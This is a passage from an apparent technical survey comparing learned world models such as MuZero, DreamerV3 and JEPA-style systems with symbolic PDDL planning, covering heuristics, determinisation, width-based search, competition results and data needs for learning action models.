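MuZero trains on segments of recorded play. It encodes the first position of a segment with h, then applies g five times, using the actions the agent took. At each step, the loss adds up the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. The target for the reward is the observed reward, the target for the value is the sum of the rewards that followed plus an estimate of the remainder, and the target for the policy is the choices that a search made in that position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transitions have no training target of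 their own. In chess, a latent state has to represent the position of a piece only insofar as this helps to predict the reward, value and policy.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search over latent states. Each simulation starts at the current state and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), summing over all actions b.

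Q is the average value found so far through action a, N is the number of times the search has tried an action, π is the predicted policy, and c varies slowly with the counts. The second term favours actions to which the policy gives high probability and which the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new state, it calls f for a value and updates the averages along the path. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The visit counts at the starting state determine the move and also become the training target for the policy, so better search improves the policy that guides later searches.

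Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how MuZero performs when it searches longer in its learned model. In Go, it matched AlphaZero, which has the true rules, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds typical of training. In Atari games, the gains from more search levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

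### Value equivalence

The theory behind MuZero's design came a year later. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator looks one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)].

Here π chooses the action a, the environment determines the next state s′, and γ discounts future rewards. Replacing the environment with a model gives a second operator. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call the model value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if both operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. The model does not have to match the environment in any other way.

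Suppose the gripper holds block B, which is equally likely to land on the left or right half of the table when put down. A model predicts that it always lands on the left. If the goal is on(A,C), two actions remain after B is down, whichever side it is on. If the goal is to have B on the right, the task is finished if B lands there. If B lands on the left, the task takes an average of four more actions, because the gripper must keep lifting B and putting it down until it lands on the right.

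| Goal | Remaining cost, left | Remaining cost, right | True cost of putting B down and continuing | Cost according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on C | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| B on the right | 4 | 0 | 1 + ½ · 4 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The error does not affect the first goal. But a planner that computes its own costs from this model will fail at the second, because it will calculate that B can never reach the right half.

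Requiring a model to give correct results for more policies and functions rules out more of the wrong models. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has a transition table with 400 entries. Grimm and colleagues proved a bound showing that correct results for 4 independent policies and 3 independent functions leave at most 280 dimensions of freedom in this table. With the same 4 policies and 10 independent functions, only the true table remains.

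A model can be useful without being accurate in every respect. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy has the same long-run value in the model as in the environment. If this holds for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Many different models can meet this requirement, and features that do not affect the task, such as the background of an image, can behave arbitrarily in them. However, the guarantee covers only one reward function, so the model may fail on a new task that depends on features it left out.

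MuZero doesn't quite reach this standard. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two small control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with those the true environments gave. The predictions became less accurate the more the evaluated policy differed from the one that had collected the data. Search still improved play over the policy network alone, partly because the network steers search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. This steering also limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does.

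### Predicting the next representation

The third design needs neither a decoder nor a reward. Yann LeCun proposed it in 2022 as the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a predictor estimates the vector of the next image from the current vector and the action. The prediction error is the squared distance between the estimate and the vector that the encoder gives for the actual next image:

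‖pred(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖².

This loss has a useless perfect solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector. The error is then zero, but the model has learned nothing. DreamerV3's decoder guards against this, as does MuZero's training to match rewards and values. JEPA developers have had to find other remedies, such as freezing an encoder already trained on photographs.

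*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds one term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. This term projects a batch of vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every direction, so its penalty would be large. The model has about 15 million weights and represents each image with 192 numbers. It does not reconstruct images during training, but a separately trained decoder could recover the general scene from those numbers. Finer details, such as the angle of a robot's gripper, were partly lost.

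Other systems mix the designs. According to *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), TD-MPC2 has a similar latent prediction loss and no decoder, but it also learns to predict rewards and values.

### Optimising a sequence of actions

LeWorldModel has no policy. The user supplies an image of the goal, the encoder turns it into a vector, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final latent state is as close as possible to that vector. It searches with the cross-entropy method:

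1. Draw many random action sequences from a probability distribution.
2. Run the predictor on each sequence and measure the distance between its final state and the goal.
3. Keep the best sequences and fit the distribution to them.
4. Repeat until the sequences stop improving.

The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Frequent replanning matters because prediction errors build up over a rollout.

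The planner can also use gradient descent instead of sampling. Because the predictor is differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the final distance, then adjust all the actions at once to reduce it. For an arm with 7 joints and a plan of 20 steps, one such calculation covers all 140 numbers, whereas random sampling has to find good values for them by trial. Gradient descent can get stuck on a plan that every small change makes worse, even if a different plan would be much better. It also doesn't apply directly to a choice between separate options, such as stack and unstack, because there are no intermediate actions between them.

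In tests on four simulated tasks, LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a similar system that uses a large frozen encoder. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It did worst relative to its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because such a simple world cannot fill 192 dimensions in the bell-curve shape that the loss requires. They also note that planning works only over short horizons.

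Because the model is trained without rewards, it is less tied to a particular task than MuZero's, and a new goal requires only a new image. But an image is more specific than a goal in PDDL. The atom on(A,C) doesn't specify where B is, while a photograph of A on C also shows B somewhere, so a plan that leaves B elsewhere will usually count as further from the goal.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

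In 2023, DreamerV3 became the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, learning by playing the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced its successor, Dreamer 4, which also collected diamonds but never played the game during training. Dreamer 4 trained on recordings of human players and then improved its policy inside its world model. That model uses a transformer instead of DreamerV3's recurrent network and generates each new latent frame from random noise in four passes.

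Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 percent of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe, a late step towards them, in 29 percent. These figures are low partly because the task is long, taking experienced human players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. People also supplied the order of the subgoals, using a fixed series of prompts to set which item the agent pursued next. A symbolic planner could have worked out this order from a description of the crafting rules.

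The researchers tested Dreamer 4's world model by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. That model, a large version of Oasis, tended to add whole structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's memory is limited to the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. In PDDL, by contrast, an atom stays true until an action deletes it.

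One response to this problem is to store memories in the weights. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026), the agent continues training while it explores a new maze, so it ends up with a separate model for each maze. In the largest of the two-dimensional mazes, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46 to 185. The best system, R2I, improved from 172 to 244, above the human average of 201 but below the 311 possible with perfect knowledge of the maze. The drawback is that the agent must keep computing weight updates as it acts.

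In robotics, V-JEPA 2 applies the third design to video on a large scale. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes training the model on over a million hours of internet video, then adding actions using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model let robot arms in two laboratories pick up and place objects by planning towards goal images. The survey *World Models* (2026) adds that this required no task-specific training or reward.

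Another group of systems, called world action models, combines the world model with the policy. DreamZero, described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), takes images and a text instruction and predicts future video frames and the robot's actions together. After each group of actions, it replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real ones, which keeps errors from accumulating. *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) lists several related systems, including OA-WAM, which reserves separate parts of its latent state for individual objects. This restores some of the structure of symbolic models, but the objects' properties still have no names.

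### Problems without predicates

Before a planner can apply the stack schema to a real table, a program has to decide from the camera image whether clear(C) is true. The neural designs skip this step because their encoders accept pixels directly. The range of problems they can therefore handle is the best evidence that subsymbolic methods are more widely applicable. With the same settings, DreamerV3 learned over 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot locomotion, Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. A symbolic planner would need a written domain description for each task and a way to extract atoms from the screen.

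Neural networks also suit continuous control, because they can take a joint angle as input as easily as a choice from a list. PDDL actions cannot take numbers as arguments. All four of LeWorldModel's test tasks have continuous actions. MuZero's tree search needs a finite set of branches, so for continuous problems *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) uses a variant that searches over a sample of the possible actions.

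The designs differ in how well they handle chance and hidden information. DreamerV3 learns probabilities for its next code from experience, whereas a PPDDL author has to supply the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The original MuZero predicts a single outcome for each action, and its developers left chance to future work. RDDL requires a written account of what each observation implies about hidden information. DreamerV3 doesn't need one, and its vector h can accumulate clues over many steps, although the maze results show that this memory can run out quickly.

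Much of this advantage comes from learning. A hand-coded subsymbolic simulator can also handle continuous actions and noise, but an engineer has to choose its state variables, and the planner needs their current values before it can start. A camera image does not provide those values directly, so working from images depends on a trained encoder, which could in principle also supply atoms to a symbolic model.

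## What can a planner compute from a written model that it cannot get from a black box?

A black-box simulator returns only the next state, while a written model also lists each action's preconditions and effects, which a planner can use before it tries any action. Most planners use these lists to compute a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost to the goal and determines which states the search explores first. Francès, Ramírez and colleagues (2017) point out in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated* that the key techniques of modern planners depend on the written description and cannot be derived from the underlying states and transitions alone. But they also built a planner that ignores action descriptions and does about as well as the best planners that use them.

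### The delete relaxation

The most widely used heuristics come from a simplified problem, the delete relaxation, in which actions never make an atom false. In the three-block example, B stands on A, C is on the table, and the goal is on(A,C). The planner works out which atoms it can reach, one round at a time:

1. The initial atoms allow the gripper to unstack B from A, which adds holding(B) and clear(A). They also allow it to pick up C.
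2. A is now clear, and handempty is still true because nothing deletes it. The gripper can therefore pick up A, which adds holding(A).
3. The atom clear(C) is also still true, so stacking A on C is possible and adds on(A,C).

The planner works backwards from the goal and keeps only the actions it needs: unstack B, pick up A, and stack A on C. The estimate is therefore 3 actions, while the shortest real plan has 4. The relaxed plan omits putting B down because the relaxation treats the gripper as empty even while it holds B.

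An estimate that is slightly wrong can still rank the options correctly:

| Situation | Action | Estimate afterwards | True cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unstack B from A | 3 | 3 |
| Start | Pick up C | 4 | 5 |
| Gripper holds B | Put B on the table | 2 | 2 |
| Gripper holds B | Put B on C | 3 | 4 |
| Gripper holds B | Put B back on A | 3 | 4 |

An agent that always takes the action with the lowest estimate solves this problem in four steps. With only a simulator, the planner could count the goal atoms that are still false, but that count stays at 1 until A is on C. It cannot run the relaxation in the simulator, because the relaxed problem includes situations that cannot occur in the real one, such as a gripper that is both empty and holding B.

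The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, because any real plan also works when nothing becomes false. A heuristic that never overestimates the number of steps remaining is called admissible. The search algorithm A\*, which always expands the state with the lowest sum of steps so far and estimated steps remaining, finds a shortest plan if its heuristic is admissible. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so planners approximate it. The planner FF (Fast Forward), from 2000, uses any relaxed plan it can extract quickly. Chen and colleagues note that this makes its estimate inadmissible, whereas LM-cut, another heuristic based on the relaxation, is admissible. FF also uses the relaxed plan to pick out "helpful" actions, which at the start include unstacking B but not picking up C.

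### Landmarks, invariants and pattern databases

A landmark is an atom that every plan must make true at some point. To test an atom, the planner takes the relaxed problem, removes every action that adds the atom, and checks whether the goal is still reachable. Without the actions that add clear(A), for instance, the gripper could never pick up A. From the start state, this test finds four landmarks still to achieve: holding(B), clear(A), holding(A) and on(A,C). It misses ontable(B), because B must be on the table before the gripper can stack A on C, but in the relaxed problem B can stay in the gripper. The count of four equals the number of actions needed only by coincidence, since unstacking B achieves two of the landmarks and putting B down achieves none. LAMA, which won the 2011 competition, combines landmarks with FF's heuristic.

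A planner can use a written model to prove a mutual-exclusion invariant, meaning that certain atoms are never true together. In a blocks world with blocks A, B and C, exactly one of handempty, holding(A), holding(B) and holding(C) is true at the start. Picking up or unstacking a block deletes handempty and adds one of the others, while putting down or stacking does the reverse. So exactly one of the four is true in every reachable state. A million states from a simulator could all fit this pattern without proving that it always holds.

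Planners use invariants to shrink the description of a state. In a problem with three blocks, each block is on the table, on one of the two others, or in the gripper, so one variable with four values can replace four atoms. Doing this for every block reduces the number of combinations from 65,536 to 1,024, of which 22 are reachable.

To build a pattern database, the planner ignores most of a problem's variables, solves the simplified problem exhaustively, and stores each simplified state's distance to the goal in a table. Ignoring variables can create shortcuts but cannot remove a real path, so the stored distance never exceeds the true distance. Suppose the planner keeps only A's position, clear(A) and handempty. It still has to clear A, empty the gripper, pick up A and stack it, which gives the correct distance of 4. If it keeps only A's position, the estimate falls to 2.

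### Actions with uncertain outcomes

A written probabilistic model lists every outcome of an action, so a planner can replace the action with one or more deterministic actions. This is called determinisation, and the best-known planner that uses it is FF-Replan, which won the first probabilistic competition in 2004. Suppose that in the blocks world a stacked block slips onto the table with probability 0.25. One form of determinisation splits stack into two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always slips, and lets the planner choose between them. FF then finds the usual four-step plan using the first. If A slips during execution, FF-Replan makes a new plan from the resulting state. This is the best possible policy in this example, with the expected cost of about 4.67 calculated earlier.

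FF-Replan fails when bad luck is irreversible, because it plans as if the agent could choose the outcome. Suppose the quick way to stack a block takes one action but has a 25 percent chance of dropping and shattering the block, while a careful way takes two actions and never slips. FF-Replan chooses the quick method because it gives a shorter plan. With ten blocks to stack, it succeeds with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, while the careful method always succeeds. Replanning doesn't help, since no plan can repair a broken block. Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux collected problems like this in 2007. In one, a car can get a flat tyre on any road, and the shortest route has too few spares.

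Another form of determinisation keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. If a necessary action works 40 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing, then in the simplified model it never works, so the planner finds no plan.

A planner can also make a simulator deterministic by fixing its random numbers in advance. But each set of numbers gives only one sampled future, and a rare outcome may not appear in any of the samples.

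SPUDD (Stochastic Planning Using Decision Diagrams), which Jesse Hoey and colleagues introduced in 1999, keeps the probabilities and computes the value of every state. It stores these values in a decision diagram, a graph that tests one variable at a time and ends in a number. Branches that lead to the same results merge. For the factory with twenty machines, a table of values would have 1,048,576 entries. If a state's value depends only on how many machines are running, a diagram needs just 210 tests and 21 final numbers, because after each test, branches with the same count of running machines merge.

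SPUDD starts with diagrams from the written model, which give the rewards and the probabilities of each variable's next value. It then applies the equation for V\*, in its reward form, to whole diagrams, so one operation updates many states. The saving disappears when few states share a value. If the machines earned 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of running machines would have its own total, and the diagram would be as large as the table.

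Recent planners for RDDL use the text in other ways. DiSProD, for example, calculates gradients from the written model and uses them to improve its actions. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes a probabilistic track in which entrants received each problem as a Gym environment and as a written model. Of the 29 teams that registered, four reached the final stage, three with model-free reinforcement learning and one with DiSProD. Only the DiSProD team submitted a program that the organisers could evaluate. A single finished entry is weak evidence about the two approaches, and neural models can supply gradients too, as described earlier.

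### Which costs a black box shares

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for STRIPS without variables. With probabilistic actions, deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

Planning with a black box is at least as hard in general as planning with a STRIPS model. Francès and colleagues note that a program can translate a STRIPS problem into a simulator in linear time, so a fast method for every simulator would also be a fast method for STRIPS. There is no equally simple translation in the other direction, and a simulator can hide information that a written model states. Suppose a door has twenty switches, all off, and opens only when ten particular switches are on and the rest are off. In PDDL, the precondition for opening the door lists the required positions,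 and the delete relaxation gives the exact plan length of 11 actions, ten to flip switches and one to open the door. From a simulator, a planner can learn only that the door cannot be opened yet. A breadth-first search would go through all 431,910 combinations with nine or fewer switches on before it reached any with ten.

Written models also have a drawback, because a planner that replaces the variables in their schemas with objects can run out of memory before it starts searching. With 100 objects, a schema with five variables can produce ten billion instantiated actions. In Labyrinth, a domain from the 2023 competition, the agent moves through a maze that it can also rearrange, so it can eventually get between almost any two places in one step. Taitler and colleagues say that this makes instantiation difficult. In their results for the satisficing subtrack, which rewards short plans, 15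 of the 22 planners scored zero on the domain.

A simulator avoids this problem if it can produce the applicable actions for one state at a time. "Lifted" planners also avoid it, because they work with the schemas directly. They led the 2020 competition for hierarchical problems, but nearly all the winners and runners-up in 2023 used instantiation, so instantiation is often worthwhile when memory allows.

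### Searching with only a simulator

Width-based search looks for novel states, so it does not need action descriptions. Its simplest form, IW(k), is a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if it contains a combination of at most k atoms that no earlier state contained. IW(1) keeps only states with a new atom, while IW(2) also keeps states with a new pair of atoms.

The three-block problem shows why pairs matter. After unstacking B, the search tries putting it on the table and on C, then picks up A in both cases. If it happens to examine the case with B on C first, holding(A) is no longer new when it reaches the state with B on the table. IW(1) then discards that state, which is the one that leads to the goal. IW(2) keeps it because holding(A) and clear(C) have not been true together before.

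With twenty blocks, there are 441 atoms and about 97,000 pairs of atoms, so IW(2) keeps at most about that many states, far fewer than the blocks' possible arrangements. Geffner notes that IW(2) can still find a shortest plan for placing any one block on any other. Most benchmark domains are similarly easy when the goal is a single atom. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) partly explains this by relating the difficulty to how many atoms an agent must consider at once to follow an optimal policy for the whole domain. The door with twenty switches is harder, since IW(2) would never turn on more than two of them.

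For goals with several atoms, Francès and colleagues used a best-first search that ranks states by novelty instead of discarding those that are not novel. It compares each state only with others that have achieved the same number of goals and subgoals. An earlier version of this planner took its subgoals from a relaxed plan, which requires the action descriptions. The simulator version runs IW(1), and IW(2) if necessary, to find a real plan for each goal separately, then uses the atoms those plans make true as subgoals.

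They tested both versions on 380 problems from 19 standard domains. The simulator version solved 282, compared with 283 for the version with access to the text, 264 for LAMA and 172 for a variant of FF. The gap between the two versions varied widely by domain. In CityCar, the simulator version solved 19 problems and the other solved 5, but in Barman, the simulator version solved only 9 and the other solved all 20. The simulator version was also slower on average.

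This is strong evidence that action descriptions are less necessary than planning researchers had assumed. The planner still needed symbols, though, because it measured novelty using the named atoms in the states the simulator supplied. In camera images, by contrast, almost every frame has a new combination of pixel values.

A broader benchmark also suggests some caution. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) reran 29 planners from past competitions on 42 domains. LAMA's 2011 version solved 781 problems, while two later planners based on width and novelty, LAPKT-BFWS and Approximate Novelty Search, solved 661 and 709. Levitron, which combines several methods, solved the most, with 953. The width-based planners were competition entries for PDDL, so the benchmark does not directly test the simulator version.

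For some problems a simulator is the only practical option. In *Classical Planning with Simulators*, Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner applied planning algorithms to Atari games, which have deterministic actions but no compact PDDL model.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method MuZero uses, also needs only a simulator. It is slow when rewards are rare, and Francès and colleagues give this as the reason classical planners don't use it. In the blocks problem, every simulation that ends before A is on C counts equally as a failure. MuZero overcomes this with trained value estimates. The RDDL planner PROST also uses tree search, but takes its initial estimates from a determinised version of the written model.

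### Learned heuristics on the Rubik's Cube

A learned heuristic can replace one derived from a written model. DeepCubeA, a program for solving puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube, trains a neural network to estimate the distance to the solved state. It uses the estimate in a weighted A\* search, which accepts somewhat longer solutions in return for speed. Training requires only applying moves to the cube, so a black-box simulator is sufficient.

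Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues (2023), in *On Solving the Rubik's Cube with Domain-Independent Planners Using Standard Representations*, compared DeepCubeA, which searches with a learned heuristic, with planners on 200 scrambled cubes. They gave the planners 30 minutes and 3.5 gigabytes of memory per problem. They tested two symbolic descriptions of the cube, one in PDDL and one in SAS+, a notation whose variables can have more than two values.

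| Source of the heuristic | Solved with PDDL | Solved with SAS+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 66 |
| FF's relaxed plan | 113 | 123 |
| Pattern databases | 78 | 123 |

DeepCubeA solved all 200 problems, using its own representation of the cube as an array of 54 stickers. No planner solved a problem that needed more than 13 moves, while DeepCubeA produced solutions of up to 26 moves. Part of the gap may come from the search method, since the planners used ordinary A\*, which usually explores more states than the weighted version DeepCubeA used.

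How the same puzzle was encoded also made a large difference. The SAS+ description has 20 variables, whereas the planner's automatic translation of the PDDL version produced 480 two-valued variables, evidently because it failed to find invariants that would let it group the atoms. Pattern databases solved 45 more problems with the SAS+ description.

The figures on solution quality are harder to interpret. Muppasani and colleagues report that all the planners' solutions on this set were optimal, compared with 18 percent of DeepCubeA's. Their test only checks for neighbouring moves that could be merged, so it can miss a shorter solution that takes a different route. They also trained DeepCubeA without half turns, so it used two quarter turns wherever the planners could use one move. On a second set of 200 cubes, scrambled with quarter turns only, its share of optimal solutions rose to 78.5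 percent. The comparison leaves out training, which only DeepCubeA needed, so it cannot show how many cubes someone would have to solve before training the network became worthwhile.

### Learners and language models in recent competitions

The 2023 competition tested learning across ten domains. Entrants' programs had 24 hours per domain to learn from about 100 easy problems and were then tested on 90 new ones, many harder. The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5 out of a possible 900. Two planners with no training on these domains scored higher: LAMA with 517.6 and the portfolio planner Fast Downward Stone Soup with 574.1. Muninn, which learns a value function with a neural network, scored 226.3, although the organisers ran it without the graphics processors it was designed to use. GOFAI depends on written models. It learns which instantiated actions a plan is likely to need, so that the planner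 can leave out the rest.

Learned heuristics can still be useful despite this result. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) notes that in domains such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a nearly perfect compact policy is hard or impossible to learn. Even there, a learned heuristic can speed up a search, and the search can correct some of the heuristic's errors.

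Language models have since produced stronger heuristics by writing them as programs. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models for several Python heuristic functions for each domain, tried them on training problems and kept the best. With the simple planner Pyperplan, search without a heuristic solved 120 of 720 test problems. FF's heuristic, which is calculated from the written model, solved about twice as many (243), and the best set of generated heuristics solved 373. Generating the heuristics cost about $7.

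Some language models can also produce whole plans. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 205 problems from domains in the competition's learning track, one more than LAMA. When the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the PDDL files with arbitrary ones, GPT-5 solved only 152, while LAMA still solved 204. LAMA uses only the logical structure of the text, so a name such as "stack" doesn't affect it, but GPT-5 evidently also used the names. Several newer generations of models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

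A language model can write a heuristic for a planning model that is not in PDDL. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026) started from program code that generates the possible next states. Their method was competitive with existing planners on many benchmarks and also solved problems that are hard to express in planning languages, such as those with complex numeric constraints. Although the search can run this code as a black box, the language model can read its text when writing the heuristic.

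## How much data does each kind of model need?

An engineer can write a PDDL domain by hand without any recorded experience, so the amount of data matters mainly for learned models. How much data they need depends on how widely the learner can apply each observation. A few examples may be enough if seeing A stacked on C also counts as evidence about stacking B on D. A learner that applies the observation only to the exact arrangement of blocks in which it happened needs a separate example for every arrangement.

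### One schema for 59 million arrangements

In Blocks World, ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways when the gripper is empty, and eleven blocks in 824 million. A program by Massey (2024), *Compute the number of states for an n-block Blocks World planning problem*, counts these arrangements by dividing the blocks into towers and ordering the blocks within each tower. Three blocks have 13 arrangements: 6 with one tower, 6 with two towers and 1 with every block on the table.

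For ten blocks, a tabular learner would need about 351 million entries, one for each action in each state, including states in which the gripper holds a block. It has to try each action at least once in each state to fill these entries. The four action schemas for blocks world cover all these cases.

To see how few examples a schema needs, suppose a learner knows the predicates of the blocks world but not the preconditions of stack(x, y). Filling the predicates with x and y gives 11 candidate atoms. Four come from "on", counting on(x, x) and on(y, y), which the learner has no reason to exclude. Two each come from ontable, clear and holding, and the last is handempty. The learner can then proceed as follows:

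1. Treat all 11 atoms as preconditions.
2. After each successful stack, remove every atom that was false just before it.

In the three-block example, the gripper stacks A on C while C is on the table. This first observation leaves only holding(x), clear(y) and ontable(y) as candidate preconditions. A second observation, in which y stands on another block, rules out ontable(y) and leaves the correct preconditions.

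Examples will not always be so convenient, but a bound covers the general case. Call a set of preconditions bad if it would wrongly forbid more than a fraction ε of future stacks. The chance that a bad set survives m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are 2^11 possible sets, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most 2^11 · e^(−εm). Keeping this below δ requires

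m ≥ (1/ε)(ln 2^11 + ln 1/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20 × (7.62 + 3.00), or about 212.4. So 213 examples are enough to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that the learned preconditions wrongly forbid at most 5 percent of stacks. The number of blocks does not appear in the formula.

A learner that treats stack(A,C) as unrelated to stack(B,D) needs far more examples. With ten blocks, it has 131 candidate atoms for stack(A,C) alone, so by the same formula it needs 1,876 examples. It must then start again for each of the other 89 pairs of blocks.

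### Published bounds and their assumptions

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends this procedure to whole domains with SAM (Safe Action Model) learning. SAM removes preconditions as above and records as an effect any atom whose value changes. The resulting model is safe, meaning that every action it allows is really possible and has the predicted result. But it may forbid actions that would have worked, so a planner using it may miss some plans.

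Their bound counts traces that include the state before and after every action:

m ≥ (1/ε)(2 ln 3 · N + ln 1/δ).

N is the number of ways to fill every predicate with the parameters of every action. The 3 appears because a list of preconditions or effects can contain an atom, its negation or neither. At 5 percent, the bound is 324 traces for a small delivery domain with a truck and packages, where N is 6, and 1,467 traces for the blocks world, where N is 32.

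In practice, SAM needed far less data than the bound requires. It recovered the correct ten-block domain from a single trace with 22 transitions, while FAMA, an earlier algorithm, needed two traces and 40 transitions. One trace was enough in 11 of the 12 domains that Juba and colleagues tested. But they stopped each test when the learned model matched the true one, which they already had. Someone without the true model would not know when to stop, so the bound is still useful, though very pessimistic.

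The paper also isolates the effect of schemas in a small example, applying the same learning rules with and without them. With one truck, one package and three locations, the version with schemas learns the full domain from eight transitions. The version without schemas needs at least ten, one for each instantiated action, and would need more for each added location.

All these results assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, that preconditions are simple lists of atoms, and that future problems resemble those in the traces. They also assume that the learner observes its predicates without error and, probably most importantly, that it has the right ones. Suppose a block is glued to the table and no predicate describes glue. The learned schema cannot distinguish this block from a loose one, so it will wrongly allow the gripper to lift it, however many traces of successful actions there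 are. Irrelevant predicates do much less harm. Ten useless predicates with two arguments each would add 40 candidate atoms to the stack action and raise the number of examples needed from 213 to 767. Some algorithms, such as SIFT, do not need to be given predicates because they infer them from the traces.

Juba and colleagues expect that SAM could handle random observation errors at a known rate, though the model would then be safe only with high probability. If actions also have uncertain outcomes and the error rates are unknown and vary between predicates, they think learning a safe model is probably impossible.

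Learning more complicated rules takes more data too. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) considers actions whose effects depend on further conditions. The number of traces its algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of those conditions, and the paper proves that no safe learner can avoid this. In the problems used for the proof, a safe learner cannot allow the action needed for a goal until it has seen an example with that goal, so it has to see most of the possible goals. Schemas therefore save the most data when the true rules are short.

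### Objects and relations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning agents can benefit in the same way. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) uses Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. There are 25 positions for the taxi, 5 for the passenger (including inside the taxi) and 4 destinations, which makes 500 states. With six actions, a tabular learner has 3,000 state-action pairs to try. It has to discover each wall separately, and again for every combination of passenger position and destination.

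Diuk and colleagues instead describe the world as objects belonging to classes such as Taxi and Wall. One rule for driving north covers all 26 wall objects. The action moves the taxi up one cell unless a wall touches the taxi's north side, in which case it has no effect.

Their algorithm, DOORMAX, learns such rules by comparing situations in which an action had the same effect. It represents each state by seven true-or-false terms, written as a string of digits. If driving east moves the taxi one cell from both 1001001 and 1000001, DOORMAX merges the two into 100\*001, where the star marks a term that makes no difference, in this case whether there is a wall to the west. It also compares different kinds of effect. After the taxi moves from x = 2 to x = 3, "add 1 to x" and "set x to 3" both fit the data, but a second move to x = 4 fits only "add 1 to x".

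For one action, one attribute and one kind of effect, DOORMAX will lack a prediction at most nk + k + 1 times, where n is the number of terms and k the number of different effects. With seven terms and one effect, the limit is 9, whatever the size of the grid. But the bound covers only actions that change something. In the worst case, the agent may take exponentially many failed actions before it sees the effects it needs to learn.

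*Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of a later reimplementation, reports that DOORMAX outperforms factored Rmax. Factored Rmax also splits the state into variables, but it has no objects and must be given in advance which variables influence which. DOORMAX must be given the objects and relations, so the comparison is between algorithms with different kinds of prior knowledge. People learn Taxi from much less experience than the algorithms do. Diuk speculates that this is because people already have a notion of objects and so recognise a line on the screen as a wall.

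Relational reinforcement learning expresses what the agent has learned in logic with variables. The review by Núñez-Molina and colleagues lists both Q-learning and relational Q-learning as model-free, but only the relational version as able to generalise to new states. The two therefore differ in how they represent what they learn. The review also lists deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, as able to generalise, so generalisation does not require symbols. It adds that symbolic and hybrid methods often generalise better, but its table only classifies methods and includes no measurements of them.

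Representation also affects how much a neural model learns from a fixed amount of experience. In Burchi and Timofte's tests, EMERALD scored 58.1 percent on Crafter when it represented each image as a four-by-four grid. A version that compressed each image into a single vector scored 31.8 percent with the same 30 million weights and 10 million steps of play. The grid version also refined its predictions in several passes, but still scored 51.6 percent without this refinement. The grid uses the same weights at every position, much as a schema uses one rule for every block.

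### The experience budgets of neural models

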